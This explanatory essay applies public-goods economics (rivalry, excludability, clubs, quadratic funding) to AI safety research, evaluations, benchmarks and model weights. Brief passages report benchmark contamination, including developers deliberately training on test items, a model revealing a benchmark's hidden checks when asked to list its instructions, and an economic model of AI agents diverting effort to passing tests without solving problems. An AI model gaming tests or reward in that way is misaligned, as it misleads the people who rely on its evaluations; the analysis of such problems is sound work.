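# Is AI safety a public good? Rivalry, excludability and the case for outside funding

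## Two questions that sort goods into four kinds

In economics, a public good is one that many people can use at once without leaving less for each other, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. Street lighting and national defense are common examples. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that markets supply too little of such goods because people can enjoy them without paying, and many have concluded that governments should pay instead. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now call AI safety a global public good, and ask philanthropists and governments for money on the same grounds. Judging that argument requires a careful definition of the term, which economists base on two questions about how people use a good.

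### Rivalry and excludability

The first question is whether one person's use of a good leaves less for others. If it does, the good is rival. Bread is rival because whoever eats a loaf leaves none for the next person, but the light of a street lamp is not, because a second walker can use it without leaving less for the first. The second question is whether anyone can, at a reasonable cost, keep people who do not pay or qualify from using the good. If so, the good is excludable. Bread is excludable because a baker can refuse to hand over a loaf. In an example of a non-excludable good from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob pays for a streetlight but cannot stop his neighbor Sally from benefiting.

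A good can have either property without the other, so there are four kinds:

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

Bread poses few problems, because the baker can charge for each loaf and bake as many as people will buy. If nobody can keep boats out of a fishery, they will take too many fish, because part of each boat's catch comes out of the others'. A cinema can charge at the door, but when it has empty seats, the ticket price keeps out people who could have watched the film at no extra cost. Street lighting is hard to charge for, because a walker who pays nothing gets the same light.

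### Where the definition came from

Textbooks usually credit the theory of public goods to the economist Paul Samuelson and his paper *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Samuelson defined "collective consumption goods" as those for which each person's use "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good." His definition did not depend on whether non-payers could be kept out. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance.

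Musgrave started with how public services are paid for. In a 1939 footnote, he pointed out that when many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing it, but if they all do so, the service shrinks. Economists now use the term free riding for benefiting from a good while leaving its cost to others. James Buchanan brought the phrase "free rider" into public finance in 1964. Twenty years after the footnote, Musgrave observed that a circus audience consumes the show jointly, yet the circus can cover its costs by charging admission. Joint consumption alone therefore could not explain why markets fail to supply some goods. In a paper presented in 1966 and published in 1969, he set out non-rivalry and non-excludability as separate features, either of which can occur without the other. The two-by-two table followed in a 1973 textbook he wrote with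 his wife, Peggy Musgrave. Its cells contained only numbers. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists at Indiana University, put examples in them in 1977.

Samuelson never thought exclusion was the central issue. In an unpublished 1959 draft, he wrote that one could put a toll collector on an uncrowded road, then asked, "But should we?" An extra driver on such a road takes nothing from anyone else, so a toll that keeps the driver at home wastes a benefit. By 1971, Desmarais-Tremblay reports, Musgrave agreed that non-rivalry was more basic than non-excludability. Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) extended the free-riding argument from public finance to groups of every sort, defined public goods by exclusion alone, as *How Types of Goods and Property Rights Jointly Affect Collective Action* (Ostrom, 2003) notes. The choice between these criteria has practical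 consequences. A cheap way to charge for a non-rival good solves Musgrave's original problem by letting the supplier collect payment, but Samuelson's problem remains because the price still turns away people who would cost nothing to serve.

### How much of a public good is enough

Samuelson's 1954 paper also contained the condition for the right amount of such a good. With a private good, each buyer should go on buying until one more unit is worth to that buyer just what it costs, since nobody else gets anything from it. A unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so its worth is the sum of what it is worth to each person. The efficient amount is the one at which everyone's marginal benefits (the benefit of one more unit), added together, equal the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). For *n* people and an amount *q*:

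MB₁(*q*) + MB₂(*q*) + … + MBₙ(*q*) = MC(*q*)

Suppose three parties each value the *q*-th unit of a public good at 6 − *q*, and every unit costs 3.

| Unit | Worth to each party | Worth to all three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 2nd | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 3rd | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4th | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5th | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6th | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Acting separately, each party compares the cost of a unit with its own benefit. The third unit is worth 3 to each party, which just covers its cost, and the example counts that as worth buying. The fourth is worth only 2 to each, so once three units exist, whoever bought them, nobody has a reason to buy another. Yet the fourth unit is worth 6 to the three parties together and the fifth is worth 3, so by Samuelson's condition they should have five. Economists call this two-unit shortfall underprovision, meaning supply below the amount at which the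 last unit's benefit to everyone together equals its cost.

All three would gain from closing the gap. If they split the cost equally, each party gains 9 from three units (a benefit of 12 minus a payment of 3) and 10 from five units (15 minus 5). But a party that bought the fourth unit alone would pay 3 for something worth 2 to it. The gap also widens with the number of beneficiaries. With thirty such parties instead of three, the efficient amount would rise to 5.9, while separate purchases would still stop at 3.

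Free riding therefore reduces supply here but doesn't end it. It can end supply when a good can't be bought in parts and costs more than any one party would pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they share the cost equally, each gains 25. If one pays the full cost, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Whatever the other does, each does better by not paying, so the station isn't built. The three parties above avoid this outcome only because the first few units are worth their price to a single buyer.

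People also give more than this reasoning predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and privately decide how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20; a student who gives nothing while the rest give everything leaves with €28. A purely self-interested player should give nothing. Contributions are usually between 40 and 60 percent of what would be best for the group. They fall as the players repeat the game and rise when the players can talk face to face. The behavior of students playing for small sums is weak evidence about companies or governments, but the pattern fits the three-party example better than the radio station.

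It is hard to fund the good by asking people what it is worth to them, adding up the answers and sending out bills, because anyone who expects to pay in proportion to their answer has a reason to understate it. A year after his first paper, Samuelson wrote in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* of the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the optimum.

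### Clubs and crowding

Buchanan was less pessimistic. He thought that in large groups each person takes everyone else's behavior as given and free rides, much as Musgrave and Samuelson supposed. But he thought people in small groups adjust to one another, bargain, and often cooperate, provided they can exclude those who won't pay. His paper *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) is about such groups, which share the cost of a facility such as a swimming pool and keep non-members out.

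Each new member of a swimming club lowers the other members' share of the pool's cost but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose the pool costs 100, the *n* members split this equally, and crowding does each of them harm worth *n*. Each member's total burden is then 100/*n* + *n*. This is 25 with five members (20 + 5), 25 with twenty (5 + 20), and lowest with ten, at 20 (10 + 10). The tenth member saves the other nine about 1.1 each in dues and adds crowding worth 1 to each, so they gain by admitting that person. An eleventh would save each of the ten only about 0.9 and would still add crowding worth 1. A town of a hundred swimmers would do best with ten such pools.

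Textbooks classify club goods as non-rival, but Buchanan's clubs are partly rival. Without crowding, the cost per member would be 100/*n*, which keeps falling as more people join, so a club would restrict entry only to collect dues. According to Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, Buchanan wanted to show how people could pay for shared goods according to what each was willing to pay, without a planner to weigh one person's welfare against another's. On this reading, he was not trying to define a category of goods. Equal shares, as in the example, were only a simplification for him.

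### High and low in place of yes and no

In 1977, the Ostroms added examples to the table and replaced "rivalry" with "subtractability", the degree to which one person's use reduces what is left for others. They renamed club goods "toll goods" because governments, as well as private associations, supply many of them. They also treated both properties as ranging from low to high, so Buchanan's half-crowded pool fits on the scale. Finally, they gave common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, their own cell in the table.

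Economists had often grouped common-pool resources with public goods, since it is hard to keep people away from either. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, give an experimental reason to separate them. A person who overuses a common-pool resource directly harms the other users, and once users can punish overuse, cooperation increases from round to round, whereas contributions in public goods games tend to fall.

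Later readers of the Ostroms have also argued that excludability depends on technology and institutions as well as on the good itself. Rayamajhee and Paniagua's best example is the Maine lobster fishery. Before 1920, license holders kept intruders off their grounds by destroying the intruders' gear. Then motorboats let lobstermen travel farther and stay out longer. In southern Maine, where the coast is full of deep bays, the license holders could no longer watch their grounds. In the north, where the lobsters were the same but the coast is straighter, they kept control with small changes to how they worked.

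Whether a good is excludable can depend as much on law as on equipment. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. British lighthouses often drew their income from dues that ship owners paid in port, by the ton and the voyage, although John Stuart Mill and later Samuelson considered lighthouses a clear case of something no private person would build for profit, on the grounds that passing ships cannot be made to pay. Ships can be kept out of a harbor, so tying the light to the harbor made it possible to charge for the light too. Buchanan went furthest and held that, with flexible enough property law, physical exclusion is possible "in almost all imaginable cases". The way a good is supplied can also affect whether it is excludable, because if a government gives the good away, nobody has much reason to invent a way of charging for it.

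Rayamajhee and Paniagua conclude that nothing about a good's classification is inherent, which seems too strong for rivalry. They argue that videocassettes made films rival, because a cassette that one household has bought is no longer available to another. But only the cassette is rival, since any number of households can watch the same film on their own cassettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for the steam engine. Each engine is rival and excludable, but the idea of the engine is non-rival, and it is excludable only if a patent protects it.

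### What the term does not mean

A public good in this sense need not be good for the public, and it can be unwelcome to some of the people who receive it. A pacifist cannot opt out of national defense, and a playground may be a nuisance to neighbors without children. Bread and medicine do the public a great deal of good, but they are private goods.

The term also doesn't mean a good that the state supplies. The economist Mishan complained that it misleads beginners, and has misled economists, because it calls to mind courts, highways and police, when the distinction must hold regardless of who owns or manages the good. States supply many rival and excludable things, such as school lunches and housing for the poor, for which Musgrave coined the term "merit wants". Private broadcasters supplied radio that anyone with a set could hear. The political scientist Margaret McKean blames part of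 the confusion on the words, since people use "public" and "private" for kinds of rights as well as kinds of goods. Buchanan warned in a 1968 book chapter, *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (on Econlib), that no real good fits the pure definition exactly, and that economists should, at least provisionally, stop using the classification to decide what a community ought to organize collectively.

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the smoke from a factory or the pollination that a beekeeper's bees provide to the orchard next door. Anyone who pays for a public good creates a beneficial externality, because others enjoy the good too. But an externality doesn't have to come from a public good. The orchard's gain from the bees is an externality even if pollination is rival and the beekeeper could withhold it by moving the hives.

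Public goods also differ in reach. Fire protection serves a town, while national defense serves a country. A global public good benefits people in all or most countries, as slowing climate change does. Neighbors can often keep a street clean through talk, habit and mild disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such voluntary arrangements are likely to work less well when the beneficiaries live on opposite sides of the world.

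## Which kind of good are safety research, evaluations and model weights?

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argue that the safety of AI systems is a public good. They define a safe system as one that people can steer and that inhibits clear misuse, such as political violence. They call its safety non-excludable because nobody has to pay to benefit from it, and non-rival because any number of people can benefit.

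Scientists from China and the West reached the same conclusion through a different argument at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that people could lose control of advanced AI or use it maliciously, with catastrophic results for all of humanity. Because these risks are global, the scientists wrote, it is necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

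That argument leaves out the two tests. A good can matter to many countries and still be rival or excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives the examples of a cross-border oil reserve, which is a private good, and a satellite network, which is a club good.

A March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that people who call AI safety a global public good have quite different goods in mind. It lists seven: technical safety, scientific understanding of AI, the ability to govern it, infrastructure for developing it, human agency, a shared stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity. A table gives each a non-rival and a non-excludable aspect. A good is non-excludable if no one can withhold it, but several entries describe how people could share the good. The entry for technical safety is that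 standards "can be shared globally", but so can a film, and its owner can still withhold it. The entry for development infrastructure is that resources are openly accessible, although the paper later describes computing infrastructure, research funding and specialized talent as both rival and excludable.

### The outcome, the knowledge and the inputs

To test for rivalry and excludability, it is enough to separate three things people call AI safety: an outcome (a low risk of harm), the knowledge of how to achieve it, and the researchers and computers that produce the knowledge.

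Chan and colleagues' argument best fits the outcome of safety work. If developers avert a catastrophe that would have reached everyone, people who paid nothing for the work are protected too, and protecting one person leaves no less safety for others. The argument fits less well when the harm would fall mainly on a product's own users. Chan and colleagues mention Microsoft's search engine chatbot, which behaved aggressively and manipulatively. A company with a better-behaved chatbot protects its own customers from such behavior and can refuse to serve anyone else, so this kind of safety is a club good. Cars have both kinds of safety, since seat belts protect the people inside and good brakes also protect people crossing the road.

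Any number of developers can use knowledge of how to make AI safe at the same time, but whoever owns that knowledge can keep it from outsiders. One of Chan and colleagues' examples is a dataset of human preferences, in which people have compared a model's answers so that developers can train it to give less harmful ones. Such data are expensive to collect but cheap to copy. They are a public good if the developer publishes them and a club good with one member if it keeps them secret.

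Blomquist and colleagues expect restrictions on safety knowledge to be temporary. They write that intellectual property can hold back a new method for a while, but that the knowledge ultimately influences practice across the field, where open papers and code have been the norm. A company can abandon that norm, however. They also suggest that competition between states might make some safety methods less than fully non-rival, because the same methods can make AI more capable. A competitor who adopts such a method shrinks the first user's lead, but the method works as well as before, so only the lead is rival. Protecting that lead is a reason to keep the method secret, which affects whether the method is excludable.

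The inputs are private goods. A researcher who spends the day on one project cannot spend it on another, and the employer decides which project that is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes the same point about compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among capability research (which makes models more powerful), safety research and customers. Their shares *x*, *s* and *i* have to add up to one:

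*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

The company starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. It can roughly triple the safety share by taking compute from customers, which raises safety to 14.8 percent and lowers the customers' share to 35.2 percent. Or it can take the compute from capability research, which raises safety to 14.3 percent, lowers capability research to 40.7 percent and delays new capabilities by up to 1.2 months. The delay is short partly because Gan assumes that the pace of research rises only with the square root of compute, so cutting compute by nearly a fifth slows research by about a tenth.

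These shares are assumptions, but Gan also cites the accounts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Serving paying customers took no more than 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and no more than 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covered research of all kinds, internal use and free users, so the accounts don't show how much went to safety. The excess demand makes the compute rival. If chips stood idle, a safety experiment would take nothing from customers, just as an extra driver takes nothing from others on Samuelson's uncrowded road.

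In the same model, safety compute builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later date, and using that knowledge doesn't deplete it. A funder of safety research therefore pays for private goods, such as salaries and chips, and the resulting knowledge is public only if the researchers publish it.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and its parts are also different kinds of good. A published method or result is a public good, because any number of customers, regulators and rival developers can use it. In a private audit, the auditor's time is a private good, and the report is a club good, which the client can show to a few people or to nobody.

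Testing an unreleased model requires access, which the developer can refuse. IDAIS called on states to require audits before release, with outside auditors given enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. Such a law would change who gets access, but access would remain excludable. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes work on secure testing infrastructure that would let auditors examine a model thoroughly without giving anyone a chance to steal it.

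### Leaked test items

Developers often compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Testing a model on these questions doesn't make them less useful, but training on them does, because the model may then answer from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways in which test questions get into training data. Developers scrape the websites that host a benchmark, or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train a model further on collections of similar questions, and some deliberately include the test questions to rank higher.

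*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much this kind of exposure changes a score, using 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on a private fact that a model could not work out from the task. Singh trained one version of each model on the facts for half the tasks and another version on the facts for the other half, so every task had one version that had seen its fact and one that had not. Models that had not seen the fact scored about 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, exposure still added between 3.2 and 10.3 points, so rewording a leaked question may not be enough to make it a valid test again. The size of the gain is a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks, because skill could not help with these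 tasks and the training repeated each fact many times.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures leakage in real benchmarks. The researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let each model keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if they had not shown it to the model and the model reproduced both the question and its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case including a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems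 without having seen them before.

An open benchmark is therefore non-rival when people test with it and rival when they train on it. Since anyone can download it, it resembles a common-pool resource such as a fishery. A developer who trains on the items gets a better score, but everyone who uses the benchmark to compare models loses information. The loss is less complete than in a fishery, where a fish that one boat catches is gone for all the others. The problems that ERNIE had memorized could still test DeepSeek's model fairly well. However, the damage can spread, because other developers build on published models and may inherit what those models have memorized. Fish stocks can also replenish themselves, whereas people have to write new test questions. Some open benchmarks seem to have held up, since none of the four models reproduced a complete item from three of the 20.

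A benchmark's owners can keep its items secret, which makes the items a club good. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends keeping evaluation resources secure so that developers cannot game them. But secrecy stops outsiders from checking the questions, and hiding the items from a model during the test is not enough to protect them. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found signs of such hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Chan and colleagues propose excluding developers through a public trust that controls access to training data and could keep test items out of it.

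### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights to itself and sells answers through an interface supplies a club good. The service is slightly rival, like Buchanan's swimming pool, because every answer takes up computing time. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief posts them online, anyone can copy them without leaving less for others, so they come close to a public good. The developer cannot reverse the release, because it cannot delete other people's copies.

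Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models "quasi-public goods" because they are non-rival but excludable and have large effects on outsiders. The usual term is a club good with externalities. Zhang and Zhang also try to measure how public a model is by averaging scores from 0 to 1 for non-rivalry, non-excludability and net externalities. On this index, OpenAI's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 (2019) to 0.37 for GPT-4 (2023), as the company turned from open research to commercial products. A developer can keep its later models closed even though it cannot take back those it has already released openly.

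The index is less convincing as a comparison between companies. Llama and Qwen both have published weights, but Llama gets 1.00 for non-rivalry and Qwen 0.30. Zhang and Zhang base this score on usage limits and on numbers of users or downloads. Those figures can show that a service is crowded, but downloading a file doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. If the score for externalities is left out, since they aren't part of the economist's definition, Qwen averages 0.65 and Claude 0.64, although Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. The scores for non-excludability make more sense. Qwen gets 1.00 because its licence, Apache 2.0, is highly permissive, Llama gets 0.75 because its licence is more restrictive, and the closed models get 0.30. But a licence restrains only people who obey it or whom the owner can take to court.

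The similar term "digital public good" refers to a standard of openness and good practice. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, gives this status to software, data, content and AI systems that meet nine requirements. These include an open licence, documentation, respect for privacy, relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and a design that does no harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Alliance's registry held 241 goods at the start of 2026, but that no AI system had yet gained formal recognition. Published weights can be a public good in the economist's sense and still fail this standard, for example because they are not relevant to the development goals.

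Stinckwich and colleagues also point out that an open licence is of little use to people without the data, hardware and expertise to run a model. This limits who benefits from published weights, but it doesn't make the weights rival or excludable. Similarly, a radio broadcast is a public good even though listeners have to buy a radio.

### Findings that developers share with each other

Developers can also share safety findings only among themselves, which makes the findings a club good. The *Singapore Consensus* explains why competitors might do this. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, because some safety advances give little competitive edge and an accident would harm everyone. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information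 and standards. Its examples for AI include ways of verifying claims about a system, standards for managing risk, some risk evaluations, and thresholds at which a risk calls for action.

The contributors had wide sharing in mind, but their reasoning supports sharing within a club almost as well. Two aircraft makers can get much of the benefit by sharing findings only with each other. Knowledge doesn't get crowded like a swimming pool, so developers would need other reasons to limit membership, such as the fear that a newcomer will leak a weakness to attackers or take findings without contributing any. People outside the club may still benefit from the added safety, as airline passengers do, but outside researchers and small developers cannot check the findings or build on them.

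The table below gives the cell for each item and the changes that would move it.

| Item | Kind of good | What would move it to another cell |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of a catastrophe that would reach everyone | Public good | Nothing, as long as the harm would reach everyone |
| Safety features that protect only a product's users | Club good | Free access for everyone would make them a public good |
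| Published safety method or data | Public good | An enforceable patent or licence would make its use a club good |
| Secret safety method or data | Club good with one member | Publication or a leak would make it a public good; sharing with selected developers would only enlarge the club |
| Researchers' and auditors' time | Private good | Nothing, though publishing their work creates a public good |
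| Compute | Private good | Idle capacity would make it a club good until demand caught up |
| Published evaluation method or result | Public good | Putting future results behind a paywall would make those a club good |
| Private audit report | Club good | Publication, voluntary or required by law, would make it a public good |
| Access to an unreleased model | Club good | Publishing the weights would make it close to a public good; a law giving auditors access would only enlarge the club |
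| Open benchmark items | Similar to a common-pool resource | Keeping new items secret would make those a club good; reliably keeping items out of training data would make them a public good |
| Weights behind a paid interface | Club good | Publication or theft followed by release would make them close to a public good |
| Published weights | Close to a public good | Enforcing a restrictive licence would move them toward a club good, but nobody can recall the copies |

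## Does the market supply too little, and who should pay?

The case for outside funding of AI safety has four steps:

1. Safety work benefits people who do not pay for it.
2. When a developer decides how much to spend, it counts only its own share of the benefit.
3. It therefore spends less than would be best for everyone.
4. Philanthropists or governments should make up the difference.

The first three steps apply Samuelson's condition, which compares the cost of one more unit with its total benefit to everyone. The fourth step needs a further argument, because there are other ways to close a gap in spending.

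In a 2002 paper on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the first three steps into one sentence. He wrote that reductions in these risks are global public goods and "may therefore be undersupplied by the market". One contributor to the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* quotes this remark. Another compares the problem to building a lighthouse and points out that, without a market price, nobody knows how much people would pay to avoid the risk.

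Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim and not the developer. Competition further weakens the incentive, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The courts may not correct this, since responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders and users. The analysis supports the claim that the market supplies too little safety, but because Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, it doesn't show that donors or taxpayers should pay for more.

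Who should pay depends on whether a developer's actions benefit or harm others. A developer that publishes a safety method its rivals can use gives away a benefit, which is a reason to subsidize it. If its product endangers outsiders, that is a reason to charge it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, described this second problem as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The expert wrote that developers could earn trillions from AI that automates the economy, but would never have to pay for the deaths if it caused human extinction.

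### Safety as a selling point

Customers pay for some kinds of safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations make businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would win customers. Trout expects competition to reduce frequent accidents like these, but not rare catastrophes, because preventing an unlikely disaster gives a company no reliable advantage over its rivals. As evidence, Trout cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories suggest haste, but they don't show how far safety spending falls short.

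Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models the frequent kind of accident. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do, and each firm then negotiates a fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency bears the cost. A firm's cost per unit of output is

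*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^β

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data shrinks that penalty. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the penalty.

In this model, firms invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profits, because part of what a firm gains from a safer chatbot is business taken from its rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total. For two firms whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), with β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put safety about 15 percent above the level that is best for industry profit. That is still about 13 percent below the level that is best for "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from the products to the profits. With products this similar,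 competition pushes safety above the market-welfare level only when there are at least eight firms. Market welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms can invest more than is best for the industry and still invest too little for the public.

The provider has a weaker incentive than the firms to invest in safety training, because its training helps every firm that uses the model but it earns only what it can negotiate in fees. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it captures half of the gain. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety training if they acted together, but they negotiate separately. The models end up less safe unless the firms do enough training of their own to fill the gap. That costs more in total, because each firm repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

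Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it counts against the general claim that markets neglect safety but not against Bostrom's narrower claim about existential risks.

### Losses that no firm counts

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a loss that all firms share. In the model, firms give AI agents computing capacity, which each agent divides between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Each agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the agent's own score on the unauthorized task.

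Prices limit how much capacity the agents divert from useful work. When the agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that diverts still more capacity gives up more profit.

However, diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. A 10 percent chance of losing half of all output, for example, lowers a firm's expected profit by 5 percent but does not change the agent's score, so diversion becomes more attractive by comparison. Owners raise the risk for everyone when they install more AI capacity, but each ignores this effect because a single firm barely changes the probability. Under certain conditions, people would be better off if all firms cut their capacity slightly.

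Pinter does not measure the size of this effect. For a rough idea, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk. These answers are guesses by the kind of system that Pinter's model describes.

The assumption that every firm is tiny fits the many users of AI better than the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. A large AI developer could be such a member. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out that value and cost everyone else a hundred times as much. A safety project that lowers the probability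 of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $1.5 billion to the shareholders. If the project costs $1 billion, the company should pay for it even if its rivals contribute nothing.

Now suppose the next such reduction costs $2 billion. It is still worth only $1.5 billion to the shareholders, so the company stops, although it would be worth another $150 billion to everyone else. A privileged group can therefore get some of the good without outside help but still get too little, like the three parties who bought three units instead of five.

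It is harder to say how far actual spending falls short, because that requires estimating how much each further dollar reduces the risk and what that reduction is worth to everyone. The $150 billion in this example depends entirely on an assumed loss and an assumed effect.

### Why companies give away model weights

Published weights are close to a public good, yet companies can have commercial reasons to pay for training and then release the weights, as Amazon, Mistral and several Chinese companies have done. Amazon rents out computers, so it may earn more when customers have a free model to run on them. A company whose models trail the leaders' may gain more from wide use than from selling access. A free model can also force competitors to lower their prices. If these gains cover the cost of training, the company will release the weights without a subsidy, even if others benefit too.

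These releases are evidence that some companies will supply open weights without outside money, but not that the market supplies what it should. A company that wants customers for its computers has less reason to publish training data or thorough safety tests, which might be more useful to researchers than another model.

Companies could also release the weights of too many models. People can use a downloaded model for fraud or cyberattacks, and a company has little reason to count harm to strangers when it decides whether to release one. Samuelson's condition adds up losses as well as gains, so if a model would do outsiders more harm than good, it is efficient to keep its weights private, and a subsidy for releasing them would make matters worse.

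### Matching, charging and insuring

A donor or government that wants to close a shortfall could pay for the missing safety work directly, or it could match what developers contribute. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula for this, now known as quadratic funding. A project's total funding *F* is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

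If three developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, of which the matching fund pays $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million and the others give nothing, the project gets $3 million and the fund pays nothing. The formula gives more matching money to projects that many contributors value.

It also corrects the shortfall in the three-party example. When the three parties contribute equally, each extra dollar from one of them raises the total by about three dollars, so a unit that costs 3 costs its buyer only 1. The fifth unit is worth 1 to each party, so they now buy the efficient five units. Of the total cost of 15, the parties contribute 5 and the fund adds 10.

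Someone still has to provide that 10, and contributors can cheat. A developer that gives $9 million under its own name gets no match, but if it sends $1 million through each of nine subsidiaries, the project gets $81 million. The larger problem for AI safety is that the formula counts only the people who contribute. If thirty parties benefit and only three contribute, funding still stops at five units instead of the efficient 5.9. Matching developers' contributions would reduce free riding among developers, but it would leave out the far larger number of people their models could harm.

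A charge on whoever creates the risk would take those people into account. One contributor to *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* argues that risky behavior is the scarce resource, because if society will accept only a limited total risk, each developer's risk leaves less room for others. On this view, developers are like boats sharing a fishery and should pay for what they use up. The charge would also raise money, whereas matching costs money.

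In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise investment in safety, and a minimum safety standard never lowers it. But both reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at public expense. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption even when the harm is bad advice from a chatbot. Setting the right fine for a catastrophe that has never happened would be harder still, and nobody could collect the fine if the catastrophe killed everyone.

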